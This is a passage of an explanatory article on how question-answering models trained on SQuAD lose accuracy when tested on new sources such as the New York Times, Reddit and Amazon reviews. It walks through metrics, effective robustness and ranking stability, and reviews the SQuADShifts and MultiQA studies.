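# Natural distribution shift in question-answering models: loss of accuracy on new sources and its effect on benchmark rankings

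## Question-answering tests and how distribution shift is measured

A question-answering model is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Researchers usually train it on one collection of questions and test it on other questions from the same collection. Natural distribution shift occurs when the test material comes from a different source, for instance when a model trained on Wikipedia is tested on newspaper articles, forum posts or product reviews. This material differs from the training data only in the way that sources of text ordinarily differ, and nobody has altered it to make the model fail.

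Such a change usually lowers a model's score, and anyone who wants to use the model on new text needs to know by how much. It may also change how models rank against each other. This matters because people choose models by their ranking on a benchmark, a standard test on which many teams report scores. A model that beats another on questions about Wikipedia may not beat it on questions about product reviews. The size of the loss and the stability of the ranking need different measurements.

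### Extractive question answering and SQuAD

Much of the research concerns extractive question answering, in which the model receives a question and a passage and must answer by selecting a span, a run of consecutive words, from the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) includes an example passage on weather, which states that precipitation "falls under gravity". The correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The answer to another question, about where water droplets collide with ice crystals, is "within a cloud".

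The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), built by Rajpurkar and colleagues, became the usual reference point for this kind of test. The details of its construction matter because later studies change parts of the procedure. Rajpurkar and colleagues took the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a score based on the links between pages. They drew 536 of these at random and split them into 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, then had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the answers. The instructions encouraged them to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the paragraph. They produced 107,785 question-answer pairs.

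The articles were divided into 80% for training, 10% for a public development set on which teams could tune their models, and 10% for a test set. Each development and test question received at least two more answers from other crowdworkers, who were told to select the shortest span that answered it. Because the split was by article, a test question always concerns an article that the model did not see in training. But the article comes from the same 10,000, and the same kind of worker wrote the question under the same instructions.

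Stanford keeps the SQuAD test set secret. Teams upload working code to CodaLab, a platform for reproducible computing, and the organisers run it and post the score on a public leaderboard. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) noted in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* that anyone with access to the submissions could rerun them on new test sets, including sets from new domains. This later made the most controlled study of natural shift possible.

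Scores on the leaderboard rose quickly. The best system in the 2016 paper, a logistic regression over hand-designed features, reached 51.0 on the F1 measure defined below. In July 2021 a model named ANNA, from LG AI Research, took first place on Stanford's list for version 1.1 with 95.7, well above the 91.2 listed for humans. (Version 2.0, from 2018, adds questions that the passage does not answer. "SQuAD" without a number usually means version 1.1 in work on distribution shift.)

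### Exact match and F1

Two measures are standard, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of a model's answers that are identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision *P* is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

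$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "Robert F. Kennedy" and the model selects "Robert Kennedy". Both of the model's words occur in the reference, so precision is 1. The model selected two of the reference's three words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is then (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, while EM is 0.

Most questions have several references, and only the best match counts. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, average these best matches over the whole test set. For a set of *N* questions, the score is

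$$\text{F1 score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \max_{a \in A_j} v(m_j, a)$$

where *mⱼ* is the model's answer to question number *j*, *Aⱼ* the set of reference answers to that question, and *v* the overlap just computed. Papers normally multiply the result by 100.

Because this formula takes the maximum over references, extra references can raise a score but never lower it, which complicates comparison between models and people. To get a human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowdworker's answer to each question as the prediction and the remaining answers as references, so the human had one reference fewer than a model has. The human scores on the test set were 86.8 F1 and 77.0 EM. Most mismatches were over how much to include in the answer. For example, "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough" gets an F1 of 0.67 and an EM of 0, though few people would call either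 answer wrong.

Other measurements of human performance on SQuAD gave different results. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a dataset of questions on CNN articles, reports 80.7 F1 using another method, compared with the 90.5 that SQuAD's creators found on the development set. Miller and colleagues answered about a thousand SQuAD questions themselves, after practising on 500 training examples and checking their answers, and reached 95.1. The human score on a leaderboard therefore partly reflects how well people have learned the dataset's conventions for answers. A model "above human level" may simply have learned those conventions better than an untrained crowdworker.

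### In-distribution, out-of-distribution, and the two kinds of shift

Test data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source and procedure as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when either differs. For a model trained on SQuAD, the SQuAD test set is ID and questions about Amazon reviews are OOD. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) uses SQuAD as the ID reference and 15 other datasets as OOD tests.

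The distinction between natural and synthetic shift comes from research on images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, count a shift as natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and as synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness, for example by adding noise or simulated fog. Awadalla and colleagues apply the definition to text. Moving from SQuAD to questions on newspaper articles is a natural shift, while appending a misleading sentence to each SQuAD passage is a synthetic one.

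Taori and colleagues include among their natural shifts a set of ordinary, unaltered photographs that its makers selected because a particular classifier got them wrong. Scores on this set follow a different pattern, with models weaker than that classifier doing little better than chance and stronger models improving steeply. Unmodified examples can still be chosen to be hard, so evidence on ordinary changes of source should come from test sets that are neither modified nor chosen to be hard.

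### What can differ between two datasets

"Out-of-distribution" covers a lot. If someone writes questions on existing passages, as in SQuAD, the probability of an example with passage *p*, question *q* and answer *a* splits into three parts:

$$P(p, q, a) = P(p)\; P(q \mid p)\; P(a \mid p, q)$$

The distribution of a question-answering test has three parts: the choice of passages, the questions people ask about a given passage, and the answers they accept as correct. Changing the passages or questions while the accepted answer to any given question about a passage stays the same is known as covariate shift. Sometimes the accepted answers themselves change, so that the old answer to the same question no longer earns full marks, which is sometimes called concept shift.

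Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, converted 18 existing datasets to SQuAD's extractive format for a competition on generalization. They describe the datasets as differing in passages, in questions, and in the relation between the two. The last of these includes whether the person who wrote the question had seen the passage. Someone reading a paragraph tends to ask about what it contains, whereas someone typing into a search engine does not know what the answering page will look like. A few of their datasets show how the differences pile up:

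| Dataset | Source of questions | Passages | Question written independently of passage | Mean passage length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | No | 137 |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | No | 232 |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | Wikipedia | Yes | 153 |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | CNN articles | Yes | 599 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia websites | Web snippets | Yes | 784 |
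| BioASQ | Domain experts | Science articles | Yes | 248 |

Natural Questions uses Wikipedia passages, as SQuAD does, but has a different kind of question. HotpotQA also uses Wikipedia and has crowdworkers write the questions, as SQuAD does, but its questions require the reader to combine two paragraphs. NewsQA uses different passages that are four times as long as SQuAD's, and its questions come from people who had seen only the headline and a summary. If a model scores 20 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD, any of these differences between the two tests could be the cause.

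Differences in annotators and answer conventions also complicate comparisons between datasets. SQuAD's second round of workers looked for the shortest span. If one dataset's reference answer is "within a cloud" and another's would be "cloud", a model trained on the second loses a third of the F1 and all of the EM on that question in the first, even if it read the passage correctly. Converting datasets to a common format does not remove this problem and can create new ones. Fisch and colleagues warn that a multiple-choice question stripped of its options may have more than one correct answer in the passage.

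Miller and colleagues point out that human F1 differs by about 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, so at least some of a model's loss of accuracy between the two may not reflect a weakness in the model. Their own test sets, SQuADShifts, were built by nearly the same procedure as SQuAD but with passages from different sources, so comparing results on them with results on SQuAD supports a claim about the effect of source text. Comparing two independently built datasets supports only a claim about the combined effect of all their differences, although that combination may be closer to the conditions in which models are used.

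### Effective robustness

Even with a clean pair of test sets, the drop in accuracy from one to the other is a poor measure of how sensitive a model is to the shift. Taori and colleagues give the example of one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first has a much smaller drop, but the second is still one percentage point more accurate on the shifted test. That extra point may come entirely from the second being a better classifier in general, so accuracy on the shifted test alone cannot show which of them copes better with the shift.

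Their solution is to ask what OOD score one should expect from an ordinary model with a given ID score. They plot many baseline models, with the ID score on the horizontal axis and the OOD score on the vertical, and fit a trend line *f* through the points. The effective robustness of a model is its distance above or below that line:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{OOD score} - f(\text{ID score})$$

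As an invented example, the trend line *f*(*x*) = 1.2*x* − 30 predicts that a model with 90 F1 on SQuAD will get 78 on the new source, a drop of 12, and that a model with 80 will get 66, a drop of 14. If both models match these predictions, both have an effective robustness of zero, and their drops differ only because their SQuAD scores differ. A third model that also has 80 on SQuAD but gets 70 on the new source is 4 points above its prediction, so its effective robustness is +4, even though it scores 8 points lower on the new source than the first model.

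Researchers often transform the scores before fitting the line, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Taori and colleagues use the logit, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), where *x* is the score as a fraction. On that scale, the step from 98% to 99% is more than 17 times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. Miller and colleagues use the probit, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which has a similar effect.

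The meaning of this measure depends on which baseline models are used to fit the line. Awadalla and colleagues used fully fine-tuned models, which are first trained on general text and then trained further on SQuAD with all their weights free to change. A value of zero therefore means that a model is as robust as a typical fine-tuned model, which may itself lose 15 points.

A training method can also raise effective robustness while lowering the OOD score, if it lowers the ID score more. Taori and colleagues found this in classifiers trained to resist small image changes designed to cause errors. On one test built from video frames, these classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points in the models for which they made the comparison. The OOD score itself is therefore a better guide than effective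 robustness for choosing a model to use on the new source.

### Agreement between two rankings

For the order of models the usual statistic is Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether the two tests put them in the same order. With *n* models there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and if there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

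Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Here are four invented models with F1 scores on a familiar test and on two new sources:

| Model | Familiar test | New source 1 | New source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 74 | 83 |
| B | 90 | 71 | 86 |
| C | 85 | 64 | 84 |
| D | 80 | 57 | 79 |

On source 1 the models lose about 20 points on average, but all six pairs keep their order, so tau is 1. On source 2 they lose under 4 points on average, but model A falls behind both B and C. Four pairs keep their order and two reverse, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Model A, which led on the familiar test, is still the best model on source 1 but only the third best on source 2.

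Tau counts every swap equally, whether the two models are ten points apart or a tenth of a point. This matters especially near the top of a mature leaderboard, where scores are close. The first three entries on Stanford's list for version 1.1 lie within 0.64 F1 of one another, and Miller and colleagues report an average 95% confidence interval of ±0.6 F1 for a single model on a new test set of about 7,900 questions. Some models with close scores would therefore swap places even on a fresh sample from the same source. Two models scored on the same questions share part of their sampling error, however, so a test can sometimes separate them even when their intervals overlap. Tau can also be high because the models compared include many old ones that score far below the leaders.

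### When models do not share a training source

Measuring robustness this way requires knowing which test is in-distribution (ID). This is easy for a model fine-tuned on SQuAD, but harder when comparing models trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed the problem with image classifiers. Some were trained on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs, and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, and both groups were tested on a third set. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when a YFCC test was used instead. A model tends to score low on an ID test that does not match its training data, so the trend line predicts a low out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which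 the model easily exceeds.

Shi and colleagues propose predicting the OOD score from several ID tests, one per training source. In one of their comparisons, this cut the apparent advantage of ImageNet-trained models from 3.9 points to 0.6. The method is hard to apply to large language models because they learn from much of the web, so their training text may include Wikipedia, newspapers, forums, reviews and possibly the test questions. Awadalla and colleagues keep SQuAD as the reference even for models that they prompt without any SQuAD examples. For those models, "in-distribution" is only a label for SQuAD and no longer describes the training data.

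## Rebuilding one test with new source texts

By 2020, teams had been competing on the same hidden SQuAD test set for almost four years. Miller and colleagues wanted to know whether this reuse had inflated the scores, and whether models trained on SQuAD's Wikipedia paragraphs stay accurate on other kinds of writing. They couldn't answer either question with existing datasets, which differ from SQuAD in too many ways. So they followed SQuAD's procedure to build four new test sets, one from fresh Wikipedia articles and three from other sources, and ran more than 100 leaderboard models on them.

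### Three parts of a change in score

Suppose a model makes more errors on a new test set than on the old one. Let *S* be the old test set and *S′* the new one, and let *D* and *D′* be the much larger populations of possible questions from which the two sets come. If *L* is the model's loss, for example 100 minus its F1, Miller and colleagues divide the change in loss between the two sets into three parts:

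$$L_{S'} - L_S = (L_D - L_S) + (L_{D'} - L_D) + (L_{S'} - L_{D'})$$

The equation holds because the middle quantities cancel, and each bracket on the right isolates one possible cause. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which measures adaptive overfitting. Teams keep the versions of their models that score well on *S*, and some of those versions are better only on these particular questions, so the loss on *S* can underestimate the loss on the whole population. The second bracket is the distribution gap, the effect of the shift itself. The third is the generalization gap, which is ordinary sampling error, because *S′* contains only a few thousand of the questions that it could have contained. Nobody chose the models by looking at *S′*, so standard statistics gives the likely size of this error, which is small for sets this large.

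In an invented example, a model has a loss of 10 on the old test set and 25 on a new one about product reviews. Its loss over all possible SQuAD questions is 11, and over all possible review questions 24.5. Of the increase of 15, 1 comes from adaptivity (11 − 10), 13.5 from the change in distribution (24.5 − 11) and 0.5 from sampling (25 − 24.5).

In practice, nobody can observe the 11 and the 24.5. The new Wikipedia set avoids this problem because it should come from nearly the same population as SQuAD's own test set. The distribution gap should therefore be close to zero, and a clear drop in score would point to adaptive overfitting. If scores hardly drop there but drop a lot on newspaper articles or reviews, the change of population must be responsible.

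### Repeating SQuAD's procedure

For the Wikipedia set, Miller and colleagues drew 48 articles at random from the list of 10,000 that Rajpurkar and colleagues had used, leaving out those in SQuAD's training and development sets. They used the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, to minimize changes in language over time.

The New York Times set uses articles from 2015. Newspaper paragraphs are short, so the researchers merged some with the next one. The Reddit set uses posts from January 2016 across all the site's forums. The researchers joined each title to its post, stripped the formatting and replaced every link with LINKREMOVED. They kept only posts marked as safe for work and removed other unsuitable ones by hand. The Amazon reviews all come from the "Home and Kitchen" category, so the results on this set don't cover reviews of other products, such as books or films.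 The researchers sampled passages from every source so that their lengths in characters matched SQuAD's.

| Test set | Questions | Articles, posts or reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD test set | 9,533 | 46 |
| New Wikipedia | 7,938 | 48 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 797 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 1,969 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 1,909 |

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote the questions. They used SQuAD's interface, instructions and time limit, and had to meet the same entry requirements. They earned $9.60 an hour, SQuAD's rate adjusted for inflation. As in SQuAD, at least two other workers then answered each question.

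The new data collection differed from the 2016 original in two ways. SQuAD's workers had been hired through Daemo, a platform that had since closed, so Miller and colleagues used Mechanical Turk directly. They also limited each task to five paragraphs instead of a whole article, because workers preferred shorter tasks. Any effect of these changes, or of a different pool of workers three years later, should also appear in the new Wikipedia set, so that set serves as the control for the other three.

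CodaLab had stored each submission, so Miller and colleagues ran the models with their original weights, settings and commands instead of rebuilding them. The models range from BiDAF, a 2016 neural network, to BERT and XLNet, much larger networks trained on general text and then on SQuAD.

Three students and postdocs who co-wrote the paper provided the human scores. After their 500 practice questions from SQuAD, they answered about 1,000 questions from each new set, using the workers' interface. They had no practice on the new sources, so they applied conventions they had learned from SQuAD's Wikipedia questions, much as the models did.

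### New Wikipedia articles and the test for overfitting

Miller and colleagues plotted models' scores on fresh questions against their SQuAD scores and found a straight line. It has a slope of 0.92 and an R² of 0.99, which means that the line accounts for 99% of the variation in the new scores. Models scored 1.5 F1 points lower on the fresh questions on average. If teams had overfitted the test set, the damage should have grown over time, because later models come after more rounds of feedback. SQuAD scores would have kept rising while scores on fresh questions levelled off, and the line would have bent.

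A slope below 1 means that better models lose slightly more. AllenNLP BiDAF falls only from 77.2 to 76.5, while XLNet falls from 95.1 to 92.3. Overfitting would have the same effect, so the straightness of the line does not quite rule it out. But the three human annotators fell almost exactly as much as XLNet, from 95.1 to 92.4, and nobody had selected them for their SQuAD scores. More probably, the new reference answers are a little less consistent than the old ones. Inconsistency lowers scores most for models and people who would otherwise get nearly everything right.

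SQuAD's public development set provides a second check for adaptive overfitting. Teams constantly use it to choose between versions of a model, so it should be easier to overfit than the hidden test set. Yet scores on the two sets match closely, with a slope of 0.97. Only three models fall far from the line, and all three had trained directly on the development set. The comparison can therefore detect models that have learned the answers, and it detected no others. Earlier replications of well-known image benchmarks also found no adaptive overfitting.

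The new Wikipedia set still differs somewhat from the old one. Models lost 4.6 points of exact match (EM) on it, three times their loss in F1, and humans lost 5.7. A large loss in EM with a small loss in F1 suggests that people marked the beginnings and ends of answers somewhat differently. The sample of articles may also have contributed to the losses. The set has about 165 questions per article, and the confidence intervals treat every question as an independent draw, so they understate how much the scores could change with a different sample of 48 articles.

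### Losses on newspapers, forum posts and reviews

Scores fell on all three other sources, but by very different amounts. The table gives the average losses in points relative to SQuAD. The human EM figures are averages of the three annotators' results.

| Test set | Models, F1 | Humans, F1 | Models, EM | Humans, EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 5.75 | 2.7 |
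| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 20.0 | 8.8 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 24.8 | 9.4 |

The first row is the baseline for the others, because the models lost 1.5 F1 points even on new Wikipedia passages. Beyond that loss, they dropped about 2 points on the New York Times (only about 1 in EM), 12.5 on Reddit and 16 on Amazon. Humans scored almost the same F1 on Reddit and Amazon as on new Wikipedia passages, and higher on the New York Times. These models therefore handle edited newspaper prose almost as well as new Wikipedia passages, but do much worse on informal writing by ordinary people.

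The averages cover many old and weak models. BERT-Large, which scores 92.7 on SQuAD, lost 2.1 F1 on the New York Times, 11.5 on Reddit and 11.9 on Amazon. Among models trained for SQuAD alone, the best score on Reddit was 85.4 and the best on Amazon 87.2, compared with about 92 for the humans on both. (Delphi, trained on six datasets, did better on both sources.)

How well a SQuAD score predicts the score on a new source depends on how closely the models keep to the trend line:

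| Test set | Slope, F1 | R², F1 | Slope, EM | R², EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 | 1.18 | 0.85 |

On their *squadshifts website*, which hosts the four sets for download, Miller and colleagues report that models gain roughly one F1 point on the new sets for every point gained on SQuAD. Progress on the SQuAD leaderboard therefore carried over to Reddit posts and product reviews. The fit is looser for these two sources than for Wikipedia, so individual models can change rank, but it is closer than the same models' fit on SQuAD passages with misleading sentences added.

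XLNet is the clear exception. It led on SQuAD and on the new Wikipedia set, but on the New York Times its F1 fell to 84.4 and its EM fell almost 39 points to 50.9. On Reddit its EM fell nearly 47 points. XLNet-123, a variant that scores almost the same on SQuAD, got 92.8 F1 and 86.0 EM on the New York Times. Miller and colleagues suspected a problem with unusual characters, but converting the characters to standard forms made little difference, and they give no other cause.

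XLNet was probably finding the right place in the text but selecting slightly too much or too little. On the New York Times test, it is 35 points behind XLNet-123 in EM but only 8.4 behind in F1. If the extra errors fall on 35% of the questions, each error lowers its question's F1 by about 0.24. One surplus word would lower F1 by 0.33 on a one-word answer and by 0.2 on a two-word answer. This one model probably also accounts for much of the drop in R² from 0.97 to 0.83 when the New York Times comparison uses EM instead of F1.

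### The trend line for Amazon, worked through

On Amazon reviews, AllenNLP BiDAF lost 21.0 F1 and BERT-Large lost 11.9. Comparing each model with the trend line tests whether BERT-Large's smaller loss means that it copes better with the change of source. The Amazon line fits better on the probit scale, which raises R² from 0.89 to 0.94. The probit of a score *x*, written Φ⁻¹(*x*), is the point on the standard normal curve with a share *x* of the area to its left. A score of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2.

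The following calculation is not in the paper. It uses the published scores but draws the line through just two models, so that every step can be followed by hand. On the probit scale, AllenNLP BiDAF's 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon become 0.745 and 0.156. BERT-Large's 92.7 and 80.8 become 1.454 and 0.871. The line through these two points has

$$\text{slope} = \frac{0.871 - 0.156}{1.454 - 0.745} \approx 1.01, \qquad \text{intercept} = 0.156 - 1.01 \times 0.745 \approx -0.60$$

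so the predicted Amazon score for a model with SQuAD score *x* is

$$f(x) = \Phi\left(1.01\,\Phi^{-1}(x) - 0.60\right)$$

where Φ turns a probit back into a percentage. Jenga, a model of middling strength, has 82.8 on SQuAD, with a probit of 0.946. Multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives 0.36, and Φ(0.36) is 64.0%. Jenga's actual score was 64.1. The same steps for other entries give:

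| | SQuAD F1 | Predicted Amazon F1 | Actual Amazon F1 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.0 | 64.1 | +0.1 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.4 | 85.7 | +0.3 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 85.8 | 81.7 | −4.1 |
| Humans | 95.1 | 85.8 | 92.1 | +6.3 |

XLNet has an effective robustness of −4.1, meaning that it scores about 4 points lower on Amazon reviews than expected from its SQuAD score. The humans have the same SQuAD score but do 6 points better on Amazon reviews than expected.

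Because the slope is almost exactly 1, moving from SQuAD to Amazon subtracts about 0.6 from every model's probit. That drop corresponds to more than 20 points near the middle of the scale and about 12 or fewer near the top. BERT-Large's smaller loss is therefore expected from its higher SQuAD score alone. The models had become much more accurate but no less sensitive to the change of source. The line that Miller and colleagues fitted through all the models has a probit slope of 0.95, which leads to the same conclusion.

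Jenga's close agreement with the line is partly luck. The ensemble version of Conductor-net scored 85.5 on SQuAD. The two-point line predicts 68.1 for it on Amazon, but it scored 62.3. A SQuAD score gives a good idea of what to expect on Amazon reviews, but a single model may easily be several points away from that.

### Explanations that account for little of the loss

Perhaps the new questions are simply of harder kinds. SQuAD's creators had sorted their questions by type of answer, by sentence structure and by the reasoning required, and Miller and colleagues did the same for the new sets. For each sorting they asked what score a model would get if it did exactly as well on every kind of question as it does on SQuAD, and only the proportions of the kinds changed:

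$$\text{predicted F1} = \sum_k q_k F_k$$

Here *F*ₖ is the model's F1 on questions of kind *k* in SQuAD's development set, and *q*ₖ is the share of that kind in the new set. In the paper's example, a model scores 100 on answers that are noun phrases and 75 on answers that are places. If each kind makes up half of SQuAD, the model scores 87.5 overall. On a new set with 30% noun phrases and 70% places, the formula predicts 82.5. Any loss beyond those 5 points would need another explanation.

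A program sorted the answers by type, such as number, person, place or adjective phrase. The New York Times set has more answers that are people, and the Amazon set has more that are adjective phrases. On Reddit, the change in answer types predicts a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the actual loss was 14.

**Sentence structure.** Syntactic divergence measures how much a question's grammatical structure differs from that of the sentence containing its answer. Its distribution is similar in all the sets. It predicts a loss of 1.9 points on Reddit. We can't simply add this to the 2 to 3 points predicted from answer type, because the two losses may partly come from the same questions.

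**Reasoning.** The researchers labelled 192 questions from each set by hand. In 8.3% of the SQuAD questions, the reader needed world knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage's, compared with 20.3% on Reddit and 18.8% on Amazon. Questions that required several sentences were also more common, at 16.7% on both the New York Times and Amazon compared with 8.9% on SQuAD. The formula predicts virtually no loss of accuracy from these differences. This evidence is thin because only about 16 of the labelled SQuAD questions required world knowledge, too few to tell precisely how well a model does on them.

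**Passage length.** The new passages match SQuAD's in character length, but those from Reddit and Amazon have slightly more words, and some of the new passages have more sentences. Neither difference explains the losses in accuracy.

Miller and colleagues checked whether faulty questions from careless workers could explain the lower scores on the new Wikipedia and Amazon sets. They accepted a question automatically if all three workers had given the same answer, and inspected more than 1,800 of the remaining questions in each set by hand. On Amazon, they discarded 46 questions and removed faulty answers from 282 others. Models then scored 0.09 points lower on average, so faulty questions do not explain the 17-point loss there. On Wikipedia, the same cleaning raised scores by 0.86 points, more than half of the small loss on that set.

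The predictions from proportions all assume that a question of a given kind is as hard on Reddit as on Wikipedia. They don't account for the possibility that, for example, a person's name is harder to find in a rambling post than in an encyclopedia paragraph. The results therefore rule out a change in the mix of question types as the main cause, but every type may have become harder. The predictions also test each property separately, so they would miss a combined effect of two properties.

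Miller and colleagues did find smaller proportional losses on the new sources for questions where more workers had given the same answer. People agree when a question is easy, and also when it has only one reasonable answer, so the larger losses on other questions could come from harder reading or from vaguer reference answers.

### Whether only the text changed

Miller and colleagues attribute the losses purely to the source text, since the instructions, interface and pay stayed the same. This is correct if the effect of the source text includes its effect on the questions and answers. Different passages lead people to ask different questions, which may have less definite answers. In the notation of the previous section, Miller and colleagues changed *P*(*p*) directly and kept the procedure behind the other two parts fixed, which does not guarantee that the questions and answers stayed the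 same in kind.

The opening rows of the Amazon set, displayed by the dataset-hosting company Hugging Face, show how this can happen. Some questions are like those in SQuAD. For example, when asked for the model number of a vacuum cleaner, all three workers marked "H96". Another question, about a review of a coffee pod that its writer disliked, is "Does the writer recommend the pod?" The natural answer is "no", but the answer must be a span of the review. One worker marked "I'll never use the dang thing again", another "not", and the third "don't buy this".

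All three workers understood the review, but their answers have no word in common. A model that selects "I'm not convinced" gets an F1 of 0.5 because one worker marked only the word "not". A model that selects "very weak and watery cup of coffee" gets 0, although this phrase is also a fair reason to think the writer does not recommend the pod.

Ten of the first 29 questions displayed are yes-or-no questions. That share may not be typical, because all ten concern four reviews with the same batch label, and one worker may have written them all. Still, reviews express opinions, and questions about opinions are hard to answer with a span. Miller and colleagues labelled 192 questions from each set by hand and called three ambiguous on SQuAD (1.6%) and two on Amazon (1.0%). The share did not rise on Amazon, but these counts are small.

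The human scores are the best evidence that vague answers are not the main cause. The annotators answered the same kinds of questions and were scored against the same reference answers, and they could not have scored 92 if those references were hopelessly inconsistent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the models' losses cannot come entirely from a higher Bayes error rate, the error that even the best possible answerer would make. The humans do show some effect in EM, where the exact boundaries of an answer count. They lost 3 to 4 points more on Reddit and Amazon than on new Wikipedia articles, while the models lost 15 and 20 points more. If vagueness lowered the models' scores as much as the humans', it would explain about a fifth of the models' extra loss in EM and hardly any in F1.

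But it may well lower the models' scores more. A person who reads "Does the writer recommend the pod?" can guess which words another person would highlight. SQuAD may contain few such questions, so a model trained on it could interpret the review correctly and still choose a span that no worker chose. The human baseline also comes from three people who had designed the experiment, with a margin of error of roughly 1 to 1.6 F1 points for each person on each set. It shows that a high score was possible, but doesn't explain why the models failed to reach it.

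People would have to judge the models' answers directly to separate misreading from an unexpected choice of words. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for newer models on four other datasets in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. Two of the researchers judged 1,288 answers from eight large language models. Their verdicts correlated at only 0.22 with the automatic EM scores and 0.40 with F1, where an F1 of 0.5 or more counted as correct. Many answers that they accepted had been marked wrong because of their form, such as "93.5%" where the reference was "93.5". They had also excluded 39 of their 200 sampled questions because the reference answer was wrong.

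These figures probably exaggerate the problem for SQuADShifts. The SQuAD models had to copy a span from the passage, so their answers had less room for harmless differences in wording than the free-form answers of language models. A weak correlation on single answers also matters less for an average over 10,000 questions, as long as the scoring is equally strict on every source. The Amazon questions give some reason to doubt that the scoring is equally strict, so part of the 17.4-point drop may reflect less agreement with the workers' wording rather than worse understanding.

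## Training on one dataset and testing on another

SQuADShifts isolates the effect of the source text, but in actual use the source text rarely changes alone. In an older and cheaper design, researchers train a model on one existing dataset and test it on others that different teams built for different purposes, so passages, questions and answer conventions all change together.

### Transfer between ten datasets

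In *MULTIQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) applied this design to ten datasets. Five were large enough to train on, and the researchers took 75,000 examples from each so that differences in the amount of training data could not explain the results. One of the five, SearchQA, consists of clues from the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, each with about 50 snippets from a Google search. The researchers trained two models: DocQA, a recurrent network that predates large-scale pretraining, and the smaller version of BERT.

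Part of their table for BERT follows, in exact match (EM). Each row is a training dataset and each column a test.

| Trained on | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA (web snippets) | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 31.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 11.8 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 37.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA (web snippets) | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | 60.7 | 8.8 |
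| HotpotQA | 54.5 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 37.3 | 24.2 |

The diagonal, where training and test data match, is essential for reading the rest. The SQuAD model falls from 78.0 on SQuAD to 31.8 on NewsQA, a drop of 46.2 points. But a model trained on NewsQA itself gets only 46.0 there, so most of the drop comes from NewsQA being a harder test for BERT, whatever the training data. Writing EM(*S*→*T*) for the score of a model trained on *S* and tested on *T*, one can split the drop in two:

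$$\text{EM}(S{\to}S) - \text{EM}(S{\to}T) = \big[\text{EM}(S{\to}S) - \text{EM}(T{\to}T)\big] + \big[\text{EM}(T{\to}T) - \text{EM}(S{\to}T)\big]$$

A model trained on SQuAD loses 46.2 points when it is tested on NewsQA, of which 32.0 come from the difference in difficulty and 14.2 from training on the wrong dataset. In the other direction, the difference in difficulty is negative. The NewsQA model scores 14.4 points higher on SQuAD than on its own test, even though SQuAD is out-of-distribution for it, but it still scores 17.6 points below the model trained on SQuAD. When the SQuAD model is tested on SearchQA, it loses 69.6 points, of which 43.8 come from training on the wrong dataset.

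This calculation is not possible with SQuADShifts, because it has no training sets. Researchers cannot use it to measure how well a model trained on Reddit posts would answer questions about Reddit posts, so they have to use the human scores as the reference instead.

Even with the best choice of source dataset, models scored 31.5% lower in relative terms than models trained on the target dataset, averaged across all the tests. The one exception was CQ, a set of real Google queries with only 1,300 training examples. On CQ, the BERT model trained on TriviaQA scored 35.4, while a model trained on CQ itself scored 30.8.

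### Which differences cost most

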